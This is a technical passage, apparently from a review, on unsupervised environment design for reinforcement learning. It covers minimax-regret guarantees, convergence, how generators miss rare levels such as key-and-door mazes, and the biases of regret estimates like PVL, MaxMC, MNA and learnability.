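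Jiang and colleagues also construct an example in which random levels do this harm, with p = 0.5. Two specialist policies each earn 1 on a different one of two special levels and 0 everywhere else. Two generalist policies each earn slightly over 0.5 on one special level, 0 on the other, and slightly over 0.25 on a large number of ordinary levels. Switching at random between the specialists gives a worst-case regret of 0.5, the minimum possible. But the generalists earn slightly more on the training mix, so the student learns to switch between them instead, and its worst-case regret is almost 0.75.

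With returns between 0 and 1, the bound and the example give these figures for the regret above the minimum:

| Share of regret-chosen levels (p) | Upper bound | Example (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

At p = 0.5, the replay rate in the 2021 maze experiments, the bound is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. At p = 0.9, it implies that the student succeeds at least 80% of the time on every solvable level, provided that some policy solves all of those levels and returns are exactly 0 or 1.

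Robust PLR learns only from replays, which sets p to 1 and removes the extra term. That value is slightly too high, since with ρ at 0.3, staleness rather than score decides 30% of the replays. If we count those replays as not chosen by regret, p is 0.7 and the bound is 0.6. The true effect is probably much smaller, because stale levels also come from a buffer of high-scoring levels.

The evidence that learning from fewer random levels helps in practice is mixed. Robust PLR beat ordinary PLR in the 2021 experiments, most clearly in the racing game. But *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) reports that replay methods tend to work best when the student also trains on some unfiltered random levels. These findings don't contradict the theorem, which is only about worst-case regret in equilibrium. Random levels may help a student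 far from any equilibrium.

A second corollary covers REPAIRED, a hybrid that adds replay buffers to PAIRED. Both of its generators maximise regret, so in an ideal setting its equilibria have no extra regret. REPAIRED therefore has the same theoretical guarantee as robust PLR, but its mean return over the eight maze types was 0.4, compared with 0.6 for robust PLR and 0.4 for domain randomization. In the racing game it did better than PAIRED and worse than domain randomization. The test mazes and tracks lie at least partly outside the training space, so these results don't refute the theorem, but they do show that a guarantee in equilibrium doesn't reliably predict how well a method will do.

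### Does training reach an equilibrium?

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge, and Jiang and colleagues state that they have no guarantee of convergence. Later papers have mostly kept the minimax regret guarantee conditional on convergence. Mead and colleagues, for example, state that the student can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet PAIRED's conditions and training reaches a Nash equilibrium.

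The appendix to *SPADE* gives a newer version of PAIRED's guarantee for language models. The environment designer's reward is the gap between the model's return with a hint and without one. In any equilibrium in which the model settles on a single policy, regret is zero on every valid environment. The proof is similar to PAIRED's. If regret were above zero on some valid environment, the designer could get a higher reward by switching to it.

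This conclusion is stronger than minimal regret, but it requires stronger assumptions. A hint must always raise the model's return to the highest return any trainable policy could get without a hint. The model must also be able to learn to reproduce the hinted behaviour without the hint, in all environments at once. These assumptions guarantee that one policy is best everywhere, which rules out cases like the fork. The analysis also treats the designer and the solver as separate players, although in SPADE they are the same network. The result is still about equilibria, and there is no proof that training reaches one.

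There is direct evidence that PAIRED often doesn't reach an equilibrium. In any equilibrium, coordinated or not, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, so if the antagonist keeps doing better, training hasn't reached one. In Jiang and colleagues' 2021 maze experiments, antagonists earned higher returns than protagonists during training. The generator's reward also rose and fell as the protagonist adapted to one kind of maze and the generator then found another.

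The racing game is a clearer failure. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes a run in which the generator found tracks that exploited the protagonist early on, and the protagonist never recovered. Its mean return stayed below the antagonist's throughout. After 5 million steps it still couldn't drive simple round tracks, though the antagonist, trained with the same algorithm on the same data, found them easy. The paper's remedy is to have the protagonist imitate the antagonist as well as learn from reward.

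*Cautious Optimism* (2025) summarises general results on learning in games that suggest why this is hard. The easiest case is a two-player zero-sum game with a finite table of payoffs. If both players use learning rules whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, their play approximates a Nash equilibrium. In general games, no rule by which each player learns only from its own payoffs can guarantee this. PAIRED is a two-player zero-sum game only if the antagonist and the generator act as one player, and even then its players are neural networks rather than learners choosing from a finite table of strategies.

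Monette and colleagues argue that this last difference undermines the original analysis. In a payoff table, a player can mix strategies in any proportion, and the average payoff is linear in those proportions, so if no small change improves a player's payoff, no large change will either. This isn't true of changes to a network's weights. The student can get stuck at a policy that is only locally best, and so can a generator that is itself a network. The minimax theorem needn't hold for such a game, and Monette and colleagues consider convergence to a Nash equilibrium unlikely.

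### A convergence proof for a simpler game

Their solution is to simplify the generator. In their method, NCC (short for nonconvex-concave), the generator is just a list of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed set. The student, with weights x, and the generator, with probabilities y, play the game

min over x, max over y: Σᵢ yᵢ sᵢ(x) + αH(y)

Here sᵢ(x) is the student's score on level i, and H(y) is the entropy of the list, which is highest when all levels are equally likely. The entropy term keeps the generator from putting all the probability on one level. It also gives the generator's objective a single maximum for any given student, so simple gradient steps can find it. The generator takes much larger steps than the student so that it can keep up with the student's changes.

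Monette and colleagues prove that this procedure converges under the following assumptions:

- The set of levels is finite and never changes, episodes have a maximum length, and returns are bounded.
- The student's network is smooth, and every action and every level keeps some minimum probability.
- Both sides use plain gradient steps, with a basic policy gradient method for the student.
- The score is either regret or the negative of the student's return. Learnability doesn't qualify, because the game would no longer be zero-sum.

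*On Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, 2025) calls this the first provable convergence in the field. It is progress, but the result is much weaker than the original guarantee. The procedure finds a policy that small changes to the weights can't improve much. A student that heads straight for the cheese could have such a policy, if every small change towards walking round the corridor first makes it worse. The theorem also covers only the best policy that training passes through, which may not be the final one. Halving the tolerance can multiply the bound on the number of steps by 16.

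The entropy term also weakens the focus on the worst case. Even a perfect solution to the modified game guarantees a worst regret only within α ln N of the minimum, where N is the number of levels. That margin is about 0.27 in the maze experiments with regret, which used 4,000 levels and α = 0.032. Suppose the student has a regret of 0.3 on one of these levels and none on the others. Ignoring the minimum probabilities, the best distribution gives that level about three quarters of the training. If the regret is 0.2, the share falls to about 11%.

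The main experiments relax most of the assumptions. They use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in place of the basic method, and Monette and colleagues describe the result on their project page as "not even provably convergent". They compared it with domain randomization, PLR and SFL in three environments, with ten runs per method:

- In mazes with 60 walls, a program can calculate the best achievable return, so NCC could use true regret. Its average success rate was somewhat better than the other methods'. On the hardest mazes that were still solvable, its lead was large.
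- In XLand-Minigrid, a collection of grid worlds with varying rules and goals, NCC did considerably better than earlier methods, but only when it used learnability.
- In Craftax, a survival game, NCC with a generalised form of learnability beat the best earlier baseline and roughly matched SFL with the same score.

Of the three environments, the mazes best support the original argument. There, a generator with access to true regret, and a method designed to optimise against it, produced the most reliable students in the worst cases. The version that follows the theory more strictly was also competitive in the mazes, so the assumptions aren't entirely impractical. The gains in the other two environments are weaker evidence because they came from a score that the convergence proof doesn't cover.

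NCC is slow because it has to score every stored level in every round. In Craftax, an NCC run with learnability took about 5.6 hours, compared with 3.4 for PLR. A fixed set of levels is also a problem when useful levels are rare, so in the mazes and XLand-Minigrid, the practical version kept sampling new random levels and swapped them in when they scored higher than stored ones. In Craftax, where the random levels came from the same distribution as the test levels, a fixed set worked better.

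## Situations the generator cannot reach or rarely proposes

The minimax argument only covers levels that the generator can supply. If a kind of level never appears in training, neither exact regret nor a convergence proof will help the student with it. A generator can miss a situation in three ways, and each has its own check:

| What goes wrong | Example | How a designer can check |
|---|---|---|
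| The parameters cannot express the situation | An ambulance, in a driving simulator without emergency vehicles | Try to build the level by hand from the same parameters |
| Random sampling almost never produces it | A maze whose only route passes through a locked door | Count how often it occurs in a large random sample |
| A trained generator has stopped producing it | Sharp bends, once a racing generator has settled on simple tracks | Count how often it occurs in the generator's output at several stages of training |

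All of these checks work only for situations the designer has already thought of. An automated adversary is supposed to find the ones nobody thought of, so the checks cannot replace a generator with good coverage.

### When the parameters leave something out

Some situations are unreachable because of how the level space is defined rather than how the generator searches it, and leaving them out of training doesn't always hurt the agent. In the racing game that Jiang and colleagues used in 2021, the generator draws a track as a smooth curve through at most 12 control points. None of the 20 Formula One tracks in the test set can be drawn that way. Robust PLR still did better on them than AttentionAgent, the strongest earlier agent for this game, with less than 0.25% as many training steps. This is probably because random curves sometimes contain the same difficulties as real tracks, such as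 hairpin bends and stretches of track that run side by side.

The generator's parameters must be able to produce the kinds of difficulty the student will meet, even if they can't produce every level. A hairpin on a simple track can prepare a student for a hairpin in Singapore, but a generator that can only arrange ordinary cars can't teach a student to pull over for an ambulance.

### When a trained generator repeats itself

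A generator that learns from its score tends to repeat whatever scored well. In the racing game, PAIRED's generator favoured tracks that suited the antagonist, and its tracks became simpler during training.

Mead and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a generator to lay out a whole maze before the student enters it. Its students solved 34% of trials on ordinary test mazes, compared with 76% for students trained with domain randomization, in which the generator doesn't learn. They attribute the gap mainly to a lack of variety in the generated mazes. This is plausible, but they judged variety by looking at examples and didn't measure it. Rewarding the generator for keeping its choices random helps, but in their experience it doesn't fully solve the problem.

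PAIRED can also avoid a kind of level that it never learned to build. When Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the mazes, PAIRED's students did extremely badly on test mazes that needed the key. They attribute this to the same problem as with the dead-end corridor: the antagonist hasn't learned to use a key either, so the generator has no incentive to build mazes that need one.

### How rare is too rare?

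Suppose that one random level in 10,000 needs a skill the student lacks. The chance that n random levels include none of this kind is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ:

| Random levels drawn | Expected number of the rare kind | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 25,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |

These batch sizes are realistic. In the experiments by Mead and colleagues, SFL draws 25,000 levels at a time and keeps 1,000 of them.

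Appearing once is often not enough for a level to be stored, because it also has to get a high score. For example, the dead-end corridor appeared about a dozen times in a run of robust PLR, with roughly a one-in-ten chance of being stored each time. If that chance stayed the same, PLR would store about 1.25 corridors on average, and there would be a 29% chance that it stored none.

Rarity causes the same problem in testing. Suppose a student solves all of 10,000 randomly drawn test levels. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance of seeing no failures to 5%:

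(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0003

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that is about 3 in 10,000, and a bound of one in a million takes three million tests.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the test levels came from. If one random maze in 10,000 needs a key, a student that never uses keys has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. In a building where one route in ten has a locked door, the same student fails 10% of the time. The test result would be accurate for random mazes but almost useless for predicting how the student does in the building.

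Replay works well for levels that are uncommon but still appear in every batch. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) trained agents on pairs of a task, such as going to a ball and then to a red square, and a level, which is a set of rooms containing objects. When they drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. In the rest, the level usually lacked something the task required. Agents trained with domain randomization solved almost nothing. With Robust PLR and ACCEL, the share of solvable pairs in the buffer eventually approached 100%, and the agents did well.

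Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then drew each task so that it mentioned only objects in the level. This raised the solvable share to 83.4%. Domain randomization now matched the other methods, at about 92% on hand-designed tests, while robust PLR and ACCEL improved by only 1 to 3%. A simple rule from the designer therefore improved results about as much as the whole replay mechanism did. But the designer could write the rule only because the cause of the problem was obvious.

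A batch of 5,000 pairs contains about 135 solvable ones when 2.7% of pairs are solvable, which is plenty for the replay mechanism to choose from, but it usually contains none when only one pair in 10,000 is solvable.

### Mazes that need a key

The key-and-door mazes test what happens when the important levels are much rarer. The student gets a reward only for reaching the goal, and nothing for picking up the key or opening the door. The key matters only if several things are true at once:

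- Walls and the door together cut the student off from the goal.
- The door is the only way through.
- The key is on the student's side.

Mead and colleagues don't give a frequency for such mazes, but we can roughly estimate it for the simplest type, in which every square next to the goal is a wall except one, which holds the door. If walls cover a quarter of the squares at random, about one maze in 1,600 on a 13-by-13 grid is of this type, before checking that the student can reach the key. On a 21-by-21 grid it is about one in 5,000, because the door has more squares to land on. If the larger grid has only as many walls as the smaller one, it is about one in 50,000, because the walls are spread more thinly. Counting larger enclosures would raise these frequencies, but such enclosures need more walls in the right places.

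Editing doesn't easily solve the problem. ACCEL keeps an edited level only if it scores well, and a barrier with one gap is as easy as no barrier, since the student walks through the gap. Only the last block makes the key necessary, and nothing rewards the blocks before it. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, edits can instead raise the difficulty gradually, because one of them adds a box together with a place to put it. With its best scoring rule, ACCEL solved 51% of the Sokoban test trials, slightly more than any other method Mead and colleagues tried. But every method failed every trial on four of the 20 test puzzles.

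For the key mazes, Mead and colleagues trained students on larger grids and tested them on eight hand-designed mazes that all require the key. Each result is the average success rate over eight runs, with standard errors of 3 to 5 percentage points:

| Method | Trained on 17 × 17 | Trained on 21 × 21 |
|---|---|---|
| PLR | 77% | 43% |
| ACCEL | 57% | 31% |
| DEGen | 78% | 80% |

All three methods used the same new regret estimate, called MNA, and all solved more than 80% of trials when trained on 13-by-13 grids. The test mazes were the same for both training grid sizes, so the drop in solve rates for PLR and ACCEL comes from training.

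Rarity probably explains much of this fall, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The goal is also further away on average in a larger maze, so a beginner that moves partly at random gets fewer rewards of any kind. Counting the mazes in PLR's buffer that need the key at each grid size would help separate the two explanations.

### Building the level as the student explores

DEGen, short for Dynamic Environment Generation, avoids the problem of random supply by training a generator. It also changes when the generator acts. Because the student sees only a small patch of the maze at a time, the rest doesn't have to exist yet. An episode goes like this:

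1. The student starts at a random place in an empty, undefined grid.
2. The generator fills every undefined square that the student can currently see. For each one it chooses a wall, an empty space, the goal, the key or the door, with at most one goal, key and door per maze.
3. The student takes a step or turns. If new squares come into view, the generator fills those before the student can act again.
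4. The episode ends when the student reaches the goal or runs out of time.

This makes the generator's learning problem easier. Common regret estimates are averages of some quantity over the steps of an episode. DEGen splits this average up, giving each of the generator's choices the part that comes from the student's steps between that choice and the next, rather than giving the generator a single reward at the end. If the student does much worse than expected just after a door comes into view, the reward goes to the choices made around that time. The generator also skips squares that the student never sees, since choices about them would only add noise.

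The student's randomness adds variety, because a different route leads to a different maze. The maze therefore isn't strictly a level until the episode ends, since the generator might have put the goal somewhere else if the student had taken a different turn.

DEGen's success barely changed between the two larger grids, perhaps because the generator always works within the same small window. After training on 21-by-21 grids, DEGen's students solved at least 93% of trials on each of the five room-based test mazes, but only 39% to 61% on the three with winding corridors. On one of the corridor mazes, after training on 17-by-17 grids, PLR's students succeeded in 69% of trials and DEGen's in 23%. A learned generator can therefore have different blind spots from random sampling.

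DEGen is also slow. On the small key mazes, a run took about 26 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. Mead and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of student updates, but PLR could have made nearly four times as many updates in the time DEGen took. It would then have encountered nearly four times as many rare mazes, which might close some of the gap on 21-by-21 grids. The extra time would help less on grids where such mazes are a hundred times rarer.

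DEGen also requires a way to identify which parameters determine what the student is about to see. This is simple in a grid, but Mead and colleagues expect it to be harder in 3D games and robotics.

### Adding variety to the score

Another approach still generates levels at random but changes how it selects among them. A buffer of high-regret levels can contain hundreds of near copies, and after training on one of them, the student gains little from the rest.

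Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, proposed DIPLR, which adds a measure of distance between levels to PLR. To compare two levels, DIPLR has the current student play both and records the states it visits and the actions it takes. Comparing the levels' parameters directly wouldn't work well because the same parameters can produce quite different levels, as the eight terrain parameters do in the walking task. The distance is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of records, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. A new level's diversity is its distance from the most similar level in the buffer, and the replay probability is a weighted mix of the rankings by diversity and by estimated regret.

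In mazes, DIPLR beat robust PLR by more than 20% on hand-designed tests over ten runs. A version that used only diversity, not regret, did at least as well as robust PLR. This suggests that diversity is valuable, but it may also mean that the regret estimate was poor.

The distance measures variety in the current student's experience, not failure. A student that has never learned to use a key wanders around a closed area in a maze that needs one, much as it does in a maze with no solution. Its records look ordinary and the distance is small, although its regret is close to 1. An oddly shaped maze that the student solves easily can get a much higher diversity score.

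CENIE, which Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced, compares a level with the student's past experience instead of with the other levels in the buffer. It works in three steps:

1. Keep a window of the student's most recent states and actions in training.
2. Fit a probability distribution to them, made up of several overlapping bell curves.
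3. Let the student play the new level, and compute how improbable its states and actions are under this distribution. The more improbable they are on average, the more novel the level.

CENIE then combines the novelty and regret rankings, just as DIPLR combines diversity and regret rankings. It also avoids comparing every pair of levels, which would take about 8 million comparisons for a buffer of 4,000 levels.

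With CENIE added, robust PLR solved close to half of the trials on 51-by-51 mazes, up from less than 10%. In the walking task, ordinary ACCEL mostly replayed easy and moderate terrain, while ACCEL with CENIE included more and more challenging terrain as training went on. These results come from five runs per method.

Teoh and colleagues also measured coverage directly in the walking task. They projected all recorded states and actions onto a flat map, divided it into cells and calculated the share of cells each method had reached. Adding CENIE raised this share from 43.4% to 55.3% for robust PLR and from 42.5% to 47.6% for ACCEL. Both methods also performed better with CENIE.

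But coverage was a poor guide to which method was best. Robust PLR with CENIE had the widest coverage, while ACCEL with CENIE had by far the best test results. The projection also distorts distances, so equal areas on the map needn't represent equal amounts of variety. And a student can visit a state often and still do the wrong thing there, so only the separate tests on held-out terrain show whether the student fails less.

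DIPLR and CENIE can only rank levels that random sampling or editing has already produced, so they can't help if a batch contains no mazes that need the key. They can help if a rare level gets a low regret score by bad luck, provided the student behaves unusually in it.

### Steering a generator with estimated regret

A diffusion model can combine the variety of random levels with a search for high regret. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in many small steps. Chung and colleagues (2024) used one to design levels in a method called ADD. According to *TRACED*, the model first learns from uniformly sampled levels. When it generates a new one, each step also adjusts the unfinished level to increase a learned estimate of the student's regret.

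Steering could make rare levels far more common. If it makes a kind of level 100 times as likely, one in 10,000 becomes about one in 100. The steering signal is meant to track failure, unlike CENIE's novelty score. The variety comes from the random levels that the model learned to imitate.

ADD's regret estimate and diffusion model both have to learn from data that contains few of the rare levels. The regret estimate relies on a network that predicts the student's returns. If the student has hardly ever played a maze that needs a key, this network has little basis for predicting that the student will fail there. The diffusion model has also seen few such mazes to imitate. ADD should therefore work best for levels that combine familiar features in unusual ways, and less well for levels whose difficulty appears suddenly when the last block is placed.

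### Levels written as code

A language model that writes levels as programs can change much more than a list of parameters. It can also use information about the world from its training data to propose situations that random sampling almost never would.

DiCode, the method in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, does this for the survival game Craftax, in which the player collects resources, makes tools and descends through dungeon floors. Methods such as PLR usually choose among Craftax's random seeds, which determine the terrain but not the rules or the skills that the player needs first. For instance, every world has gnome warriors on its second dungeon floor, but students trained with the strongest earlier method got that far in only 9% of episodes. No seed starts a student in iron armour next to a gnome.

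DiCode can write such a start into a level. Each new level comes about in four steps:

1. The program picks a stored level that the student solves at least half the time, and from which it has not yet derived a level that the student can solve reasonably often.
2. A language model receives a description of this level and the student's success rates, including those for individual achievements in the ordinary game.
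3. The model describes a new level and then writes the code for it. It can change the map, the starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal.
4. The program discards code that doesn't run and adds the rest to training.

After two billion steps, DiCode's students reached the second floor in 32% of episodes. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% and a gnome archer in 11%, while students trained with the other methods never defeated either. DiCode's students had an average return 17% higher than the best alternative's. These figures come from eight runs, each tested on 1,024 new worlds.

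The ablations show that the generator needs more than expressive code. The full method had an average return of 48.6. When the language model got no information about the student or the parent level, the return fell to 41.1, about the same as with no curriculum. When the model could set goals but not change the worlds, it was 42.8. Picking parent levels at random lowered the average less, to 46.4, but success against gnome warriors fell from 15% to 0.6%, which shows that an average can hide the loss of a whole skill.

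Success rates for individual achievements measure coverage better than the share of states visited, because they track failures directly. But they cover only the achievements the game's designers listed, and the language model is given the same list when it designs levels. A weakness that doesn't correspond to any achievement would show up only if it lowered one of these rates. The game engine also limits which levels are possible, since the code can rearrange Craftax and adjust its rules but can't add entirely new mechanics.

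*COvolve* also has a language model write environments as Python code, but its student is itself a program that a language model rewrites to solve each new environment. The method keeps all earlier student programs and mixes them to maximize the lowest success rate across stored environments. It then selects the candidate environment where this mixture does worst.

The language model has to build each environment with helper functions that people wrote to prevent impossible ones. This protects the training, but it also excludes any solvable environment that the functions can't express. Coverage therefore depends partly on how well people wrote those few functions.

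The main evaluation in *COvolve* measures success on the archive of environments that the method produced. This shows whether the mixture forgets old skills, but it can't detect kinds of situations that the language model never proposed. Tests on outside environments are more informative about those gaps. In an unfamiliar town in a driving simulator, the mixture succeeded in 71% of episodes and the latest program alone in 62%, averaged over two runs. Both succeeded every time in three standard mazes, but these were much easier than the mazes in the archive, so the results reveal little about remaining blind spots. The paper lists stronger checks on diversity as future work.

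### Levels from a learned world model

Some domains have no simulator whose parameters a generator could vary. A world model, which is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens next, can serve as the simulator instead. *Imagined Autocurricula* trains such a model on data collected in advance and uses a version of PLR to choose among the worlds the model generates. The students train only in these generated worlds. They transferred well to held-out environments, even though the world model had learned from a narrower set of data.

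Tests in held-out environments, like those of DIPLR and CENIE, measure actual failures, but only in those environments. They don't show which situations a world model can generate. A designer can look up whether a maze generator includes doors, but no list of parameters describes a world model's level space, which is whatever the network learned from its recordings. If the recordings contain no locked doors, the model has little basis for generating one correctly, and a student could learn to rely on a door that behaves differently in reality.

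Mead and colleagues suggest using world models to extend DEGen beyond grids. Such a model, guided by estimated regret, could generate the student's next observation directly, without a hand-written link between parameters and observations. It would still need a regret estimate that gives high scores to the right situations.

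## Regret estimates and their biases

A generator that can produce the right levels also needs a score that ranks them highly. Playing a level many times gives a good measure of the student's return, but true regret also depends on the best achievable return, and finding that usually requires a perfect player. Practical methods therefore use substitutes for one or both quantities. Most of these substitutes are seriously flawed because they give about the same score to a solvable level that the student always fails as to an impossible one.

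### Five scores

PAIRED's score is the antagonist gap, which uses the antagonist's best return in place of the best achievable return:

Gap = (antagonist's best return) − (student's average return)

The gap underestimates regret whenever the antagonist falls short of the best possible play. It can also overestimate regret, for instance when the antagonist gets a lucky return that no policy could achieve on average.

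PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they rely on the student's value function, whose prediction in state s is V(s). Positive value loss (PVL) compares these predictions with what happened in an episode of T steps:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k , 0 ), where δ_k = r_k + γV(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and δ is the prediction error at a single step. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count in the inner sum. If γ and λ are both 1, the errors add up to the return the student got from step t onward, minus the return it predicted at step t. PVL sets negative differences to zero and then averages the results.

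PVL therefore replaces the best achievable return with the return the student has just achieved. When Jiang and colleagues introduced the estimate, they acknowledged that it is highly biased because it depends on a policy that may be poor. If the student always fails a level and predicts that it will, PVL is close to zero, even if another policy could do well there. If the student always succeeds but predicts too low a return, PVL is too high.

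Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) removes some of this bias by keeping the best return the student has ever had on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

Until the first success, R_max is 0, so any positive prediction makes the score negative. A single success sets R_max near its maximum, and from then on the score depends only on the predictions. In environments that give rewards throughout the episode, Jiang and colleagues used only the prediction at the start.

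Learnability uses no predictions. If p is the student's success rate on a level,

Learnability = p(1 − p)

On a solvable level where success earns 1 and failure 0, regret is 1 − p, where p is the student's success rate, so learnability is regret multiplied by p. If the student sometimes fails a level, its learnability is lower than its regret, and the difference is largest where the student does worst. This is intentional, since learnability is meant for finding levels the student can learn from now.

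Mead and colleagues designed Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA) to find levels where the student does worse than it could have. Suppose the mouse is two steps from the cheese and predicts a return of 0.9, but wanders off and runs out of time. In a maze without randomness, another policy could repeat the same moves up to that point. If the prediction was right, the best achievable return is at least 0.9, and the mouse fell short by at least that much.

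To turn this into a score, MNA looks n steps ahead from each step t and computes

V_max(t, n) = max over i = 0, …, n of [ r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(i−1) r_{t+i−1} + γ^i V(s_{t+i}) ]

This is the best prospect the student had at any point in those n steps, including the rewards it had already collected. Subtracting the same expression for i = n, which is where the student ended up, gives the shortfall G(t, n). MNA then averages over different values of n and over the episode:

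MNA = C × (1/T) Σ_t (1 − λ) Σ_{n≥0} λ^n G(t, n)

The experiments set λ to 0.95, which gives an average look-ahead of about 19 steps. A short look-ahead limits the effect of over-optimistic predictions, but it can miss mistakes whose consequences appear later.

The factor C is 0 if the student has never solved the level and 1 otherwise. Without it, an unsolvable level could get a high score whenever the student wrongly expected to succeed. Mead and colleagues use past success as a stand-in for solvability because checking solvability is often impractical in complex environments.

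### The worst failure gets the lowest score

Suppose the student has tried three solvable mazes, A, B and C, 20 times each. It solved A 19 times, B 10 times and C never. At the start of each maze, it predicts a return of 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. The antagonist has solved A and B at least once but always fails C.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore discounting, set λ to 1, and assume that the prediction stays the same until the outcome is known. PVL and MNA are averages over the 20 attempts.

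| | Calculation | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | p | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predicted return | V | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| True regret | 1 − p | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Antagonist gap | Antagonist's best − p | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PVL | p(1 − V) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| MaxMC | R_max − V | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Learnability | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0 |
| MNA | C(1 − p)V | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 |

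The third maze has the highest regret but comes last under all five scores. The antagonist gap is exactly right for the other two mazes, but it is 0 for the third because neither player earns any reward there. MaxMC ranks the third maze well below one that the student has almost mastered.

Removing the factor C from MNA would help only a little. The third maze would then score 0.1, above the first maze but still below the second, even though its regret is twice the second's. This is because MNA measures how far the student fell short of its own predicted return, and that prediction was very low for the third maze.

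The table also shows how PVL and MNA are related. If the predictions are accurate, V equals p and both scores average p(1 − p), the same as learnability. They differ when the predictions are wrong. At the start of a maze the student sees only a small patch, so it has to make similar predictions for many different mazes. Suppose it predicts 0.8 for all of them:

- PVL is 0.19 for a maze the student solves 95% of the time and 0.01 for one it solves 5% of the time.
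- MaxMC is 0.2 for both mazes, as long as the student has solved each of them once.
- MNA is 0.04 for the easy maze and 0.76 for the hard one.

When predictions are uninformative, PVL rises with success and MNA rises with failure. This simplification omits how predictions change during an episode, but it fits much of the experimental evidence.

### What PVL and MaxMC select in practice

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested how well the common regret estimates work in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting walls. The robot knows the direction of the goal and uses a laser scanner to sense obstacles up to 6 metres away. It controls its speed and turning continuously, so even a short route can be difficult if it has tight corners.

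The researchers ran the best student from PLR training with MaxMC on random levels and selected 2,500 of them, with equal numbers in each of ten success-rate bins. They ran the student on the selected levels again and compared each level's average regret estimate with its success rate. On solvable levels, an estimate that tracked regret would fall as the success rate rose.

MaxMC scores rose slightly with the student's success and did not correlate with learnability. PVL scores correlated weakly with learnability, but they varied so much that levels the student had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the student's poor value predictions cause these problems, because a level is hard to judge from a few laser readings.

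These correlations come from a single student, but the levels that PLR and ACCEL stored during training support them. Averaged over training and three runs per method, students already solved 84% to 97% of attempts on the stored levels. The levels' mean learnability was only 0.01 to 0.02 out of a maximum of 0.25. A random sample of levels, scored with students from a different method, also had a mean learnability of 0.01, so PLR and ACCEL were hardly better than chance at finding levels of intermediate difficulty.

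Unsolvable levels, which a good score should exclude, lowered the random sample's average success rate to 69%. The higher success rate on the levels that PLR and ACCEL picked therefore doesn't necessarily mean those levels were unusually easy. Their low learnability is stronger evidence against the regret estimates.

### Selecting by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative is Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which measures success rates directly:

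1. Draw a large batch of random levels, 5,000 in JaxNav, and run the student on all of them without training.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) for each level and keep the highest-scoring ones, 100 in JaxNav.
3. Train on levels drawn at random from this set for 50 updates. In some environments, half of the training levels are new random ones instead.
4. Discard the set and start again with a new batch.

The extra attempts take less time than one might expect, because a graphics processor can run thousands of them in parallel. A single-robot JaxNav run took about 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with PLR and 84 with robust PLR.

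To compare the methods, Rutherford and colleagues introduced a test based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. They drew 10,000 random levels known to be solvable and ran each student ten times on each. They then picked the α% of levels on which that student did worst, ran it on those levels again, and reported its average success rate in the second set of runs. The rerun matters because some levels rank among the worst only through bad luck in the first ten runs.

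The CVaR test is closer to a worst-case guarantee than an average over a few hand-designed mazes is, but like any test on random levels, it can miss very rare weaknesses. At α = 1, the result is an average over 100 levels, so failing one level of a rare kind lowers it by at most one percentage point.

In JaxNav with one robot, all methods did about equally well on the full set of levels, but SFL's students did better than those of PLR, ACCEL and domain randomization on their worst levels. With four robots, SFL had a clear lead. In ordinary mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed tests, and SFL did best on the worst levels. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomization in XLand-Minigrid, the collection of grid worlds with varying rules.

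To test whether regret itself was at fault, Rutherford and colleagues built an oracle for single-robot JaxNav. It works like SFL, but considers only solvable levels and scores them by the true failure rate, 1 − p. The third maze in the table would score 1. The oracle was the only method that matched SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed tests. When the same score was used without checking for solvability, the students did poorly because unsolvable levels ranked highest.

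Replacing MaxMC with learnability in PLR and ACCEL also improved their results, although SFL with learnability still performed best. This suggests that the score is a large part of the problem, but that how a method uses it also matters.

Learnability peaks at a success rate of 50%, and further experiments tested how much this particular shape matters. All the alternative scores gave zero to levels that the student always or never solved:

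- Giving every other level the same score was worse than learnability, but still beat PLR, ACCEL and domain randomization in JaxNav and the existing methods in XLand-Minigrid.
- Moving the peak to a success rate of 60% worked best in JaxNav, while a peak at 99% did poorly.
- A score close to true regret, highest for levels the student almost never solves, did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but struggled in XLand-Minigrid.

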